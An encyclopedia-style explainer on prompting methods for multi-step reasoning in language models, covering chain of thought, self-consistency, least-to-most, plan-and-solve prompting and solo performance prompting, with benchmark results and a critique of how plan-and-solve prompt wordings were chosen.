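# Prompting methods for multi-step reasoning: plan-and-solve, solo performance prompting, step-back prompting and branch-solve-merge

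## How prompts get a language model to reason in steps, 2020 to early 2023

Prompting methods for multi-step reasoning are ways of wording a request to a language model so that it works through a problem in stages before it answers. They change only the request, not the model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how it continues a text. Four such methods appeared between May and October 2023. Plan-and-solve prompting asks the model for a plan first. Solo performance prompting has one model write out a discussion among several characters. Step-back prompting asks for the general principle behind a question before the answer. Branch-solve-merge splits a task into parts, handles each one separately and combines the results. All four built on techniques that researchers had developed since 2020.

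### Why the wording of a prompt changes the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Post-Training*, write this probability as P(y_t | y_<t, X), where X is the prompt and y_<t is everything the model has produced so far. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

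The prompt is therefore an input to each of these computations. A prompt that ends with "The answer is" makes a number the likely continuation, while one that ends with "First," makes the start of an explanation likely, and the eventual number then also depends on that explanation.

Two common ways to pick the token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

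A prompt can also contain examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set the vocabulary still in use. A zero-shot prompt holds only an instruction, such as a request to translate "cheese" into French. A few-shot prompt puts solved cases before the new one, such as "sea otter" with "loutre de mer" and "peppermint" with "menthe poivrée" before "cheese". The paper typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit, and did not change the model's parameters. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, adding examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%. Both kinds of prompt count as direct prompting if they ask for the answer with no reasoning before it.

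Much of the evidence about reasoning prompts comes from a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), consists of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. StrategyQA, from *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), consists of yes/no questions that leave the necessary steps unstated. To answer its best-known question, which gave the paper its title, one has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the date the laptop was invented.

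### Chain of thought

Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed how much written steps affect accuracy. Their 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the GSM8K test problems when trained on full solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final number. Later the same year, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results, such as the carries in a long addition, in a "scratchpad". Most of their experiments still involved further training. In one without it, four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%.

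*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) turned this into a general prompting method. Chain-of-thought prompting is few-shot prompting in which the answer in each example includes the reasoning that leads to it. The model then imitates this format.

In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a bare answer. When the example included the steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. To answer directly, the model must do both the subtraction and the addition in the computation that produces the answer's first token. If it writes out the steps, it can do the subtraction first and then use the 3 already in the text for the addition.

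In the most prominent result, eight examples with reasoning raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to figures quoted in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues saw the gain only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and often did worse than with direct prompting. The chains also helped very little or did harm on questions that need a single operation.

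In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model continued from there. A second request then gave the model the question, its reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". With text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. A prompt with eight worked examples did better, at 93.0%, but someone has to write the examples for each kind of task.

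They also varied the sentence, keeping the model and the problems the same:

| Words added after the question | Correct on MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| (nothing) | 17.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

Adding an irrelevant phrase to the prompt doesn't improve accuracy, so the gain comes from asking the model to reason. Nobody could have predicted, though, that the words "step by step" would add 21 points.

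Some gains of this period have little to do with reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tested a model on the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, using two different phrases to extract its answers. With one phrase, adding a chain of thought raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but with the other it lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 52.3%. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so the 12.7% score probably reflects frequent failures to produce a readable yes or no.

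### Two explanations of the gain

Researchers usually give two reasons why written steps help, both of which Nye and colleagues had stated in 2021. One is that an intermediate result stays in the text, so every later token can depend on it.

The other is computation. A transformer, the network design behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3. This limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing a token, however hard the question. Each new token is then fed back into the first layer for another pass, which can build on the result of the previous one. A chain of 100 tokens therefore allows a far longer sequence of dependent operations than an immediate answer does.

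Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made the second argument precise. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve for inputs of any length. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, this excludes some simple-looking tasks, such as following a ball under one of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can do this, because each step needs only the last position and the next swap.

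Their main result relates the number of intermediate tokens, t(n) for an input of length n, to the running time of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

Here TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that such a machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens. The proof builds a transformer that simulates one step of the machine with each token it writes. How much a chain adds depends on its length:

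- If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem where it would help.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and keeps track of one of finitely many states. The cups are a case of this.
- If it grows as a polynomial of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists treat as efficiently solvable.

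*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. These theorems concern what an idealised transformer could do with some setting of its parameters, on inputs of unlimited length. They do not show that training finds such a setting. They also cannot fully explain the wrong answer of 27 to the apple problem, because two operations are well within the limits of a network with dozens of layers.

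Wei and colleagues ran controls that bear on both explanations. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. It did about as well as with direct prompting. Extra tokens alone are thus not enough, which fits the serial argument, because a dot carries no result from one pass into the next. In another control, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, and performance again did not improve, although the examples in the prompt still contained all the reasoning. The reasoning therefore has to come before the answer.

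### Self-consistency

A chain of thought can go wrong at any step, and greedy decoding produces only one chain. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed sampling several chains for the same question, comparing only their final answers and keeping the most common one.

The paper uses a GSM8K problem as an illustration. Ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats 3 for breakfast, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, so the answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. If five sampled chains end in 18, 26, 18, 24 and 18, then 18 wins the vote with three out of five. The chain that ends in 26 leaves out the eggs used for baking, and the one that ends in 24 leaves out those eaten for breakfast.

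Voting relies on wrong chains reaching different answers. Suppose each of a model's chains has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. If no two wrong chains agree, a vote among five picks the right answer about 66% of the time, since two correct chains are enough to win. If every wrong chain makes the same mistake, the right answer wins only about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting can therefore correct occasional slips, but not a consistent misunderstanding.

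Sampling 40 solutions instead of one and taking the most common answer raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% with no change to the prompt, so slips in individual solutions must have been common. This is a simple baseline for any later method that uses extra model calls. Wang and colleagues note that the method only works when the answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or options, because otherwise matching answers can't be counted.

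### The first decomposition methods

Chain-of-thought prompting did badly when the test problems were longer than the examples in the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, addressed this by decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones. The model is first prompted to list easier subproblems. It then solves them in order, and each solution goes into the prompt for the next. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", for example, it first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then adds "g". With examples of two and three words in the prompt, least-to-most prompting got 74.0% of twelve-word lists right and chain of thought got 31.8%. On SCAN, a test that involves translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, least-to-most prompting scored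 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2% when the test sequences were longer than those set aside for training.

The way to split the problem is obvious in these tasks. It is not obvious in GSM8K, where overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 60.87% to 62.39%. Accuracy on problems of five or more steps rose from 39.07% to 45.23%, while accuracy on two-step problems fell a little. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the decomposition, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed, so the difficulty lay in finding the parts. A prompt that taught the model to split math word problems also did not teach it to split questions like the one about Aristotle.

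*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that is more like writing a program. A controlling prompt uses the earlier results to produce one sub-task at a time, and sends each to a separate prompt with its own examples or to ordinary software such as a search engine. To find the initials of "Jack Ryan", one prompt splits the name into words, another extracts the first letter of each, and a third joins the letters. A sub-task that is still too hard can be split again. The method beat chain-of-thought prompting on letter-manipulation tasks and on questions that need several documents, but its parts have to be designed by hand. On two sets of mathematics problems, adding a final step that only corrected the format of the answers raised scores by 14 to 17 points.

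### What still went wrong

By early 2023, a user could make a model write out its reasoning, repeat it or divide it up, but the reasoning still had recognisable faults. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of reasoning that had led LaMDA, another Google model, to wrong answers on GSM8K. In 46% of them, the reasoning was nearly right except for a calculation error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. An obvious remedy, particularly for skipped steps, was to have the model lay out the steps before carrying them out. The work on plan-and-solve prompting also began with a count of errors.

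Models also needed correct facts, because a valid argument from a false premise can still lead to a wrong answer. And a model that could state a rule didn't necessarily apply it. When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for the order of operations in arithmetic, it gave the correct list, with parentheses first. But when they prompted it with (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3.

Irrelevant details in a problem made models more likely to get it wrong. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 easy GSM8K problems and made several hundred versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age, which is 24. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. Of the problems a model could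 solve in their original form, it solved no more than 18% in every version. This measure is strict, since a single failure ruled a problem out, but the added sentences did reduce accuracy with both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did self-consistency. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, still found significant effects in later models, on both the choice of steps and the arithmetic.

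These techniques were least suited to tasks with several constraints. For example, a story that must use ten given words has no single correct version. An ordinary chain of thought doesn't make the model go back and check that it has used every word, and a majority vote is useless when no two stories are alike. Solo performance prompting and branch-solve-merge addressed such writing tasks, while plan-and-solve and step-back prompting addressed only questions with one right answer.

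## Plan-and-solve prompting, May 2023

In plan-and-solve prompting, the model writes a plan for a problem and then carries it out, all in one reply and without worked examples to imitate. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, proposed it as a replacement for the sentence "Let's think step by step". (Their lead author, Lei Wang, is not the Wang of the self-consistency paper.)

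They started by reading mistakes. They took 100 GSM8K problems, added "Let's think step by step" to each and gave them to text-davinci-003, an upgraded version of the model that Kojima and colleagues had used. It got 46 wrong, which they sorted into three groups:

- 7 calculation errors
- 12 missing steps, mostly in problems that need many steps
- 27 misunderstandings, where the model misread the problem or its reasoning didn't hang together

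The plan was meant to fix the 12 missing-step errors. If it had fixed all of them and changed nothing else, the score on this sample would have risen from 54 to 66. Wang and colleagues suspected that the 27 misunderstandings came from the model's limits, and neither of their prompts addresses them directly.

### The two prompts

The basic version, PS, adds two sentences after the question: "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem ..."

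The longer version, PS+, keeps the plan and adds more detailed instructions:

- "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals", because a model that overlooks a number is likely to skip the step that uses it
- "calculate intermediate variables", to get the steps in between onto the page
- "pay attention to correct numerical calculation and commonsense", to reduce slips in arithmetic
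- "show the answer"

Nothing forces the model to follow its plan. The plan helps, if at all, in the same way as any other written step. Unlike least-to-most prompting, plan-and-solve needs no more calls than zero-shot chain of thought, though the plan adds some tokens.

Learn Prompting's *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, an online tutorial, compares the older prompt, "Let's think step by step", with PS on a problem about a dance class of 20 students. The task is to find the percentage who take hip-hop, given that 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the others take hip-hop. With the older prompt, the model treated 25% of the remaining students as 25% of the whole class and answered 55%. With PS, it planned to count the students in the first two groups, then those in hip-hop, and then work out the percentage. It counted 4 students in each of the first two groups,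 which left 12 of 20, and gave the correct answer of 60%. Here the plan made the mistake less likely by turning percentages into numbers of students.

### The two calls, on one example

Like zero-shot chain of thought, the method uses one call for the reasoning and another to extract the answer. In one problem from the paper, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, and the task is to find their combined weight. With PS, the model still calculated 125 + (4 × 125 − 2) incorrectly, according to Learn Prompting.

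With PS+, the first call contains the problem followed by the long instruction. The model lists the variables, beginning with Grace's 125 pounds, then writes a plan and carries it out. Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds, so together they weigh 125 + 498 = 623 pounds.

The second call adds the same answer-extraction phrase that Kojima and colleagues used, and the model returns "623".

### Results on ten datasets

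Wang and colleagues tested the prompts on text-davinci-003 with greedy decoding. Six of the ten datasets are arithmetic, ranging from addition and subtraction problems for young children (AddSub) to algebra questions with five answer options (AQuA). CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA test everyday knowledge. The other two, Last Letters and Coin Flip, are symbolic. In Last Letters, the model has to join the last letters of several names. In Coin Flip, it has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it.

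The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column gives the gain of PS+ over zero-shot chain of thought (CoT) as a number of questions, which may be off by about one because the published percentages are rounded.

| Dataset | Questions | Zero-shot CoT | PS | PS+ | Few-shot CoT | Extra questions right with PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 48 |
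| GSM8K | 1,319 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 | 38 |
| AddSub | 395 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 27 |
| AQuA | 254 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 | 18 |
| SingleEq | 508 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 33 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 58 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 65.2 | – | 71.9 | 78.3 | 82 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 63.8 | – | 65.4 | 71.2 | 37 |
| Last Letters | 500 | 64.8 | – | 75.2 | 70.6 | 52 |
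| Coin Flip | 500 | 96.8 | – | 99.6 | 100.0 | 14 |

Average accuracy over the six arithmetic datasets was 70.4% for zero-shot chain of thought, 72.9% for PS, 76.7% for PS+ and 77.6% for few-shot chain of thought. The paper's most useful practical result was that PS+ came within a point of a prompt with hand-written examples. On the commonsense questions, however, few-shot prompting stayed about six points ahead.

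The average gives AQuA's 254 questions the same total weight as GSM8K's 1,319. Across all 4,076 questions in the six datasets, PS+ answered about 222 more correctly than zero-shot chain of thought, a gain of 5.4 points. Among the arithmetic datasets, the gain was smallest on GSM8K, the only one used for the diagnosis, where PS added 1.8 points and PS+ added 2.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language of GSM8K is harder, which fits their finding that most errors on it were misunderstandings.

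They also compared their prompts with program-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it. This method averaged 73.5% and beat PS+ only on MultiArith, by 0.4 points, even though an interpreter makes no arithmetic errors. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, wrote most of the programs, so the comparison reflects differences in both prompts and models.

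Self-consistency improved accuracy much more than changing the prompt did. With ten sampled chains per question and a majority vote, "Let's think step by step" rose from 56.4% to 70.7% on GSM8K and from 69.9% to 81.7% on SVAMP. PS+ with the same vote reached 73.7% and 84.4%. On GSM8K, voting added about 14 points to the older prompt, while switching to PS+ added about 3, with or without voting. PS+ is still useful when sampling ten chains per question would take too much compute. On SVAMP, the advantage of PS+ shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7 with voting, which suggests that voting also corrects some of the errors PS+ prevents.

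### What the plan contributes

PS+ contains several instructions, and the plan is only one of them. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues ran partial versions on two datasets:

| Instruction | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4 | 69.9 |
| Extract the variables, then solve | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| Extract the variables, calculate intermediate ones, then solve | 54.8 | 70.8 |
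| Make a plan, then solve (PS) | 58.2 | 72.0 |
| All of these (PS+) | 59.3 | 75.7 |

Extracting variables without a plan lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.9 points, or about 78 questions, which is twice what PS+ gained. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing plan, and the two prompts with a plan did score highest on both datasets. But each row covers only one wording, and the prompts differ in more than the instruction in question. The results suggest only that listing the numbers in a problem doesn't help by itself and may help alongside a plan.

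The model usually wrote a plan when told to. Wang and colleagues found plans in 90 of the 100 PS outputs they examined. Whether the model then follows its plan is less clear. In one sample output, a cafeteria has ordered 42 red and 7 green apples, and only 9 students want fruit. The model planned to subtract the number of apples from the number of students, which would give a negative number, but it then calculated 49 − 9 = 40, the right answer.

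Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors again, on the same 100 GSM8K problems. Missing-step errors fell from 12 to 10 with PS and to 7 with PS+. Calculation errors stayed at 7 with PS and fell to 5 with PS+. Misunderstandings hardly changed, with 27 under the old prompt, 26 under PS and 27 under PS+. The prompts therefore reduced the errors they targeted but left the largest group, misunderstandings, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. These counts are small, though. PS removed only two missing-step errors, and PS+ reduced the total from 46 to 39, a 7-point gain in accuracy compared with 2.9 points on the full dataset.

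The conference version of the paper also reports how the presence of a plan in PS+ outputs correlates with each type of error. The correlation is −0.83 with missing steps, −0.02 with calculation errors and +0.70 with misunderstandings. The outputs that skipped a step were mostly those without a plan. This fits the idea that planning prevents omissions, but a problem that confuses the model could also cause it to both omit the plan and skip a step. The +0.70 correlation probably doesn't mean that planning causes misunderstandings. If the analysis covers only wrong answers and gives each one label, having fewer missing steps among the answers with a plan automatically leaves a larger share of misunderstandings.

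### The choice among wordings

The paper's abstract describes PS+ as better than zero-shot chain of thought on all ten datasets "by a large margin". However, the paper's code repository, *Plan and Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), lists seven different wordings under the name PS+. The paper's appendix gives the score of every wording tried on each dataset. The arithmetic rows of the table below omit the basic PS prompt.

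| Dataset | PS+ wordings tried | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Zero-shot CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 3 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 56.4 |
| AddSub | 2 | 87.8 | 92.2 | 85.3 |
| AQuA | 3 | 42.9 | 46.0 | 38.9 |
| SingleEq | 1 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 88.1 |
| SVAMP | 2 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2 | 67.4 | 71.9 | 65.2 |
| StrategyQA | 3 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
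| Last Letters | 1 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 64.8 |
| Coin Flip | 6 | 70.6 | 99.6 | 96.8 |

On all ten datasets, the PS+ score in the main results equals the highest one in the appendix. The baseline used the same single sentence for every dataset.

Wang and colleagues do not describe a separate set of questions for choosing among prompt wordings. In the checklist printed with the conference version, they ticked the items on data splits and on the search for settings, and referred readers to the section on experimental setup. That section gives the size of each dataset and the temperature, but no procedure for picking a wording. As far as the paper shows, they picked each wording by its score on the same questions used for the headline result, which favours wordings that scored well on those questions by chance. A fair method would compare the wordings on one set of questions and report the best one's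 score on another.

Some of the differences between wordings look like luck. One wording asks for "a plan" and "correct numeral calculation", and a nearly identical one asks for "a complete plan" and "correct numerical calculation". The version with "complete" did better on MultiArith, by 91.8% to 88.3%, but worse on AddSub, which is also simple arithmetic, by 87.8% to 92.2%. It's hard to see why asking for a complete plan would help with one and hurt with the other. On AQuA, the best and worst PS+ wordings are 8 questions apart, and the whole reported gain is 18 questions.

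Most of the arithmetic gain remains without choosing the best PS+ wording for each dataset. On each of the six datasets, even the lowest-scoring wording beat zero-shot chain of thought, and taking the lowest every time still gives an average gain of about 4 points instead of 6. One wording was tried on all five arithmetic datasets other than AQuA. Using it on all five would have given an average gain of 5.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the best wording on each.

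The advantage of PS+ over plain PS is less certain. PS scores 89.2% on SingleEq in the main results, but 92.3% in the appendix with an almost identical prompt sentence. Measured against the higher score, the extra instructions in PS+ add 2.4 points on that dataset rather than 5.5.

The claim is weaker outside arithmetic. Two of the three wordings for StrategyQA did worse than "Let's think step by step". On CommonsenseQA, the best wording was one written for arithmetic. It refers to variables and numerals, which make little sense for a question such as where one might find a bench among trees. In both sample outputs for this dataset, the model went through the answer options instead of following the instruction to plan, so the examples give no sign that planning raised the score.

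On Coin Flip, the first wording, a general request for a complete plan, got 70.6%, or 131 fewer correct answers than zero-shot chain of thought. Scores rose as the wording became more specific. The final version tells the model to ask at every step whether the person flips the coin and what state the coin is now in, and to take the answer from the last state. People who knew the task wrote this procedure for solving it, so its 99.6% is weak evidence of what a general planning prompt can do. The "PS+" prompt for Last Letters, by contrast, gained 10.4 points with a single general sentence, "Let's devise a plan and solve the problem step by step", and none of the instructions that distinguish PS+ from PS.

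Wang and colleagues published all these scores and list the sensitivity of GPT-3 models to phrasing as a limitation. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody can now test the wordings on new questions with the same model.

### Later models and the remaining misunderstandings

LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, soon added the idea under the name Plan-and-Execute, according to the repository. The gains didn't transfer as well to newer models. In *Achieving &gt;97% on GSM8K*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran PS+ on the same ten datasets with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and also ran it on the six arithmetic datasets with GPT-4.

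With GPT-3.5-Turbo, PS+ averaged 81.2% on arithmetic, against 80.9% for zero-shot chain of thought. With GPT-4, the scores were 91.4% and 90.6%. On MultiArith, PS+ had beaten zero-shot chain of thought by 8 points with the older model, but it scored 3.3 points lower with GPT-3.5-Turbo. It also scored lower on both commonsense datasets, averaging 65.8% against 69.2%. Zhong and colleagues were presenting their own prompt, so they had little reason to look for the best wording of PS+. But they had no more reason to favour "Let's think step by step", the zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt that outscored PS+ on these three datasets.

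A likely explanation is that the newer models already did much of what the prompt is meant to elicit. Without any of Zhong and colleagues' added instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 76.5% of GSM8K, whereas the older model had solved 56.4% even when told to think step by step. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tried plan-and-solve on Qwen3, a family of models trained to reason at length before answering, and found no noticeable difference in accuracy or the number of tokens.

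Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce the misunderstandings that remained with PS+. Their method has the model state the core question in a problem, then list the relevant information, and finally solve the problem using both as hints. This takes two more calls than plan-and-solve. The method averaged 84.9% on arithmetic with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 92.9% with GPT-4, including 97.1% on GSM8K with GPT-4. The averages were 4.0 and 2.3 points higher than with zero-shot chain of thought, larger gains than PS+ made on the same models, so prompting does seem able to correct some misunderstandings. By then, however, GPT-4 already scored 94.6% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step" alone, which left few errors for any prompt to remove.

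## Solo performance prompting, July 2023

Solo performance prompting (SPP) has a model write out a discussion among several characters before it answers. A plan may stop a model from skipping a step, but it doesn't correct a false fact or make the model check a finished draft. Zhenhailong Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) proposed SPP in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* to help with both problems. They took the idea from children's pretend play and from human groups, in which people who know different things can do better together than alone, a benefit they call "cognitive synergy".

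### Three phases in one reply

The whole discussion takes place in a single call, and one model writes every part:

1. The model lists the participants. One is always "AI Assistant (you)", the leader. The model chooses the other personas to suit the task. They can be experts, such as a film expert, or members of the audience, such as a ten-year-old child.
2. The other participants brainstorm, each offering facts or advice.
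3. The leader drafts an answer, the others criticise it, and the leader revises it. This continues until nobody objects, and the model then writes the final answer.

In the paper's formula, the model generates the final answer from texts joined in this order: the prompt, the task, the list of personas, one opening remark from each of m personas, and n rounds of discussion. Each round contains a draft by the leader and m pieces of feedback.

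The user supplies only the prompt and the task. The model writes everything else, so SPP is a chain of thought laid out as a script. The personas have no separate memories. The same parameters produce the lines of both the "Harry Potter fan" and the "film expert", and a persona's label can help only by making some continuations more likely.

### The prompt and its two examples

The instruction tells the model to "begin by identifying the participants who will contribute to solving the task" and then to run several rounds of collaboration, with criticism and detailed suggestions where necessary, until the participants reach a solution.

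Two worked examples follow, which Wang and colleagues wrote by hand. The first is a Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from 6, 12, 1 and 1, using each number once. The AI Assistant proposes (12 / (1 + 1)) × 6, and a Math Expert replies that this makes 36. The second attempt makes 24 but uses a 4, which isn't among the given numbers. The third, 6 × (1 − 1) + 12, makes only 12. The expert suggests changing the minus to a plus, which gives the solution, 6 × (1 + 1) + 12.

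The other example is a seven-line poem about quantum computers. The first letters of its lines must spell CHATGPT, and a ten-year-old must be able to understand it. A Poet checks the letters and a Computer Scientist explains the subject. A Ten year old child doesn't know the word "perplex", so the AI Assistant rewrites the poem in simpler words.

Wang and colleagues call the method zero-shot because they use the same two examples for every task and neither comes from the tasks in their tests. A prompt with two worked examples is usually called few-shot. Their prompts for direct prompting and chain of thought contained no examples, so some of SPP's advantage over those methods could come from its two demonstrations of careful work, in which one character catches another's mistakes, rather than from the personas.

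### The Jay Chou example

The paper's main example is a request for a one-paragraph background story for a character in a Legend of Zelda video game. The story has to mention the incantation of the Patronus Charm in Harry Potter, the character beheaded in the ninth episode of *Game of Thrones*, and the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album.

The preprint, *Unleashing Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, includes both results. With direct prompting, GPT-4 named its character Eddard, after the beheaded Eddard Stark. It mentioned the Patronus Charm but left out the incantation, and wrongly gave the song as "The Final Battle".

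With SPP, the model listed a Game Designer, a Harry Potter Fan, a Game of Thrones Fan and a Jay Chou Fan alongside the AI Assistant. During brainstorming, the three fans supplied "Expecto Patronum", Eddard Stark and "An Jing" ("Silence"). The AI Assistant then drafted a story, the other four approved it, and the final version contained all three answers.

The answers helped because they were already in the text when the model began the story. It could copy the song title instead of recalling it mid-sentence, which is also how intermediate results help in arithmetic. The criticism phase changed nothing in this example, since nobody asked for a revision.

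### Three tasks and their scoring

In Trivia Creative Writing, the model writes a story on a given topic, such as Harry Potter, that must include the answers to several trivia questions. The test has 100 stories with five questions each and 100 with ten, all drawn from TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that a much smaller model had failed. This made the task hard enough for GPT-4, but the scores don't show how well it answers trivia questions in general.

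A program searches the story for each correct answer or one of its listed aliases, and the score is the share of answers it finds. The score doesn't measure the quality of the writing, because even human readers struggled to say which method produced better stories. In the preprint's worked example, the expected answer to a question about the man behind The Chipmunks is David Seville. The story lost a point for naming Ross Bagdasarian Sr., although David Seville was his stage name. It got a point for "breast cancer" where the expected answer was "cancer", and scored 4 out of 5 overall.

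Codenames Collaborative consists of 50 games based on a word-association game. In one call, the model plays the Spymaster, who sees a list of words and gives a one-word hint that points to some of them, the targets. In a second call, it plays the Guesser, who sees the hint and the full list. In one game, the targets were "director", "kiss", "popcorn" and "street", and the hint was "movie". The Guesser chose "director", "popcorn", "cowboy" and "bride", which scored 2 out of 4.

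Logic Grid Puzzle has 200 puzzles from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. In each, the model must work out where a certain person lives in a row of two to five houses. In one puzzle with four houses, the flutist lives in house 2 and there is one house between the flutist and the pianist, so the pianist lives in house 4. The person with tulips lives directly to the left of the guitarist. The guitarist can't live in house 1, because there is no house to its left, so the guitarist lives in house 3 and the person with tulips lives in house 2. The sample output gave the answer as 3 and scored zero.

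### Results with GPT-4

The comparison includes Self-Refine, in which the model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it in three separate calls. The scores in the table are percentages, each averaged over two runs. One of the runs began with the system message "You are an AI assistant that helps people find information." A system message is text that comes before the user's request.

| Method | Trivia, 5 questions | Trivia, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
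|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Chain of thought | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| Self-Refine, one revision | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| SPP | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

The most reliable result is for ten-question trivia. Stories written with SPP included about 77 more of the 1,000 answers than those written with direct prompting, and SPP led by at least 7 points both with and without the system message. Its lead was smaller with five questions, and the methods tied with one. SPP therefore seems to help a model more with keeping track of many facts at once than with any single fact.

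Chain of thought did worse than direct prompting on trivia. Its prompt for this task was "Make a plan then write", which is close to plan-and-solve, and published examples suggest why it did worse. One question asks which 1970s show was based on the British series *Till Death Us Do Part*. The model planned to "mention a show" that fitted the description without naming one, then invented "Undersea Squabbles" for the Little Mermaid to watch. With SPP, a TV Show Expert correctly answered *All in the Family* before the model started the story. A plan can postpone recalling a fact until the model is writing the story. However, Wang and colleagues chose these examples and didn't count how often this happened.

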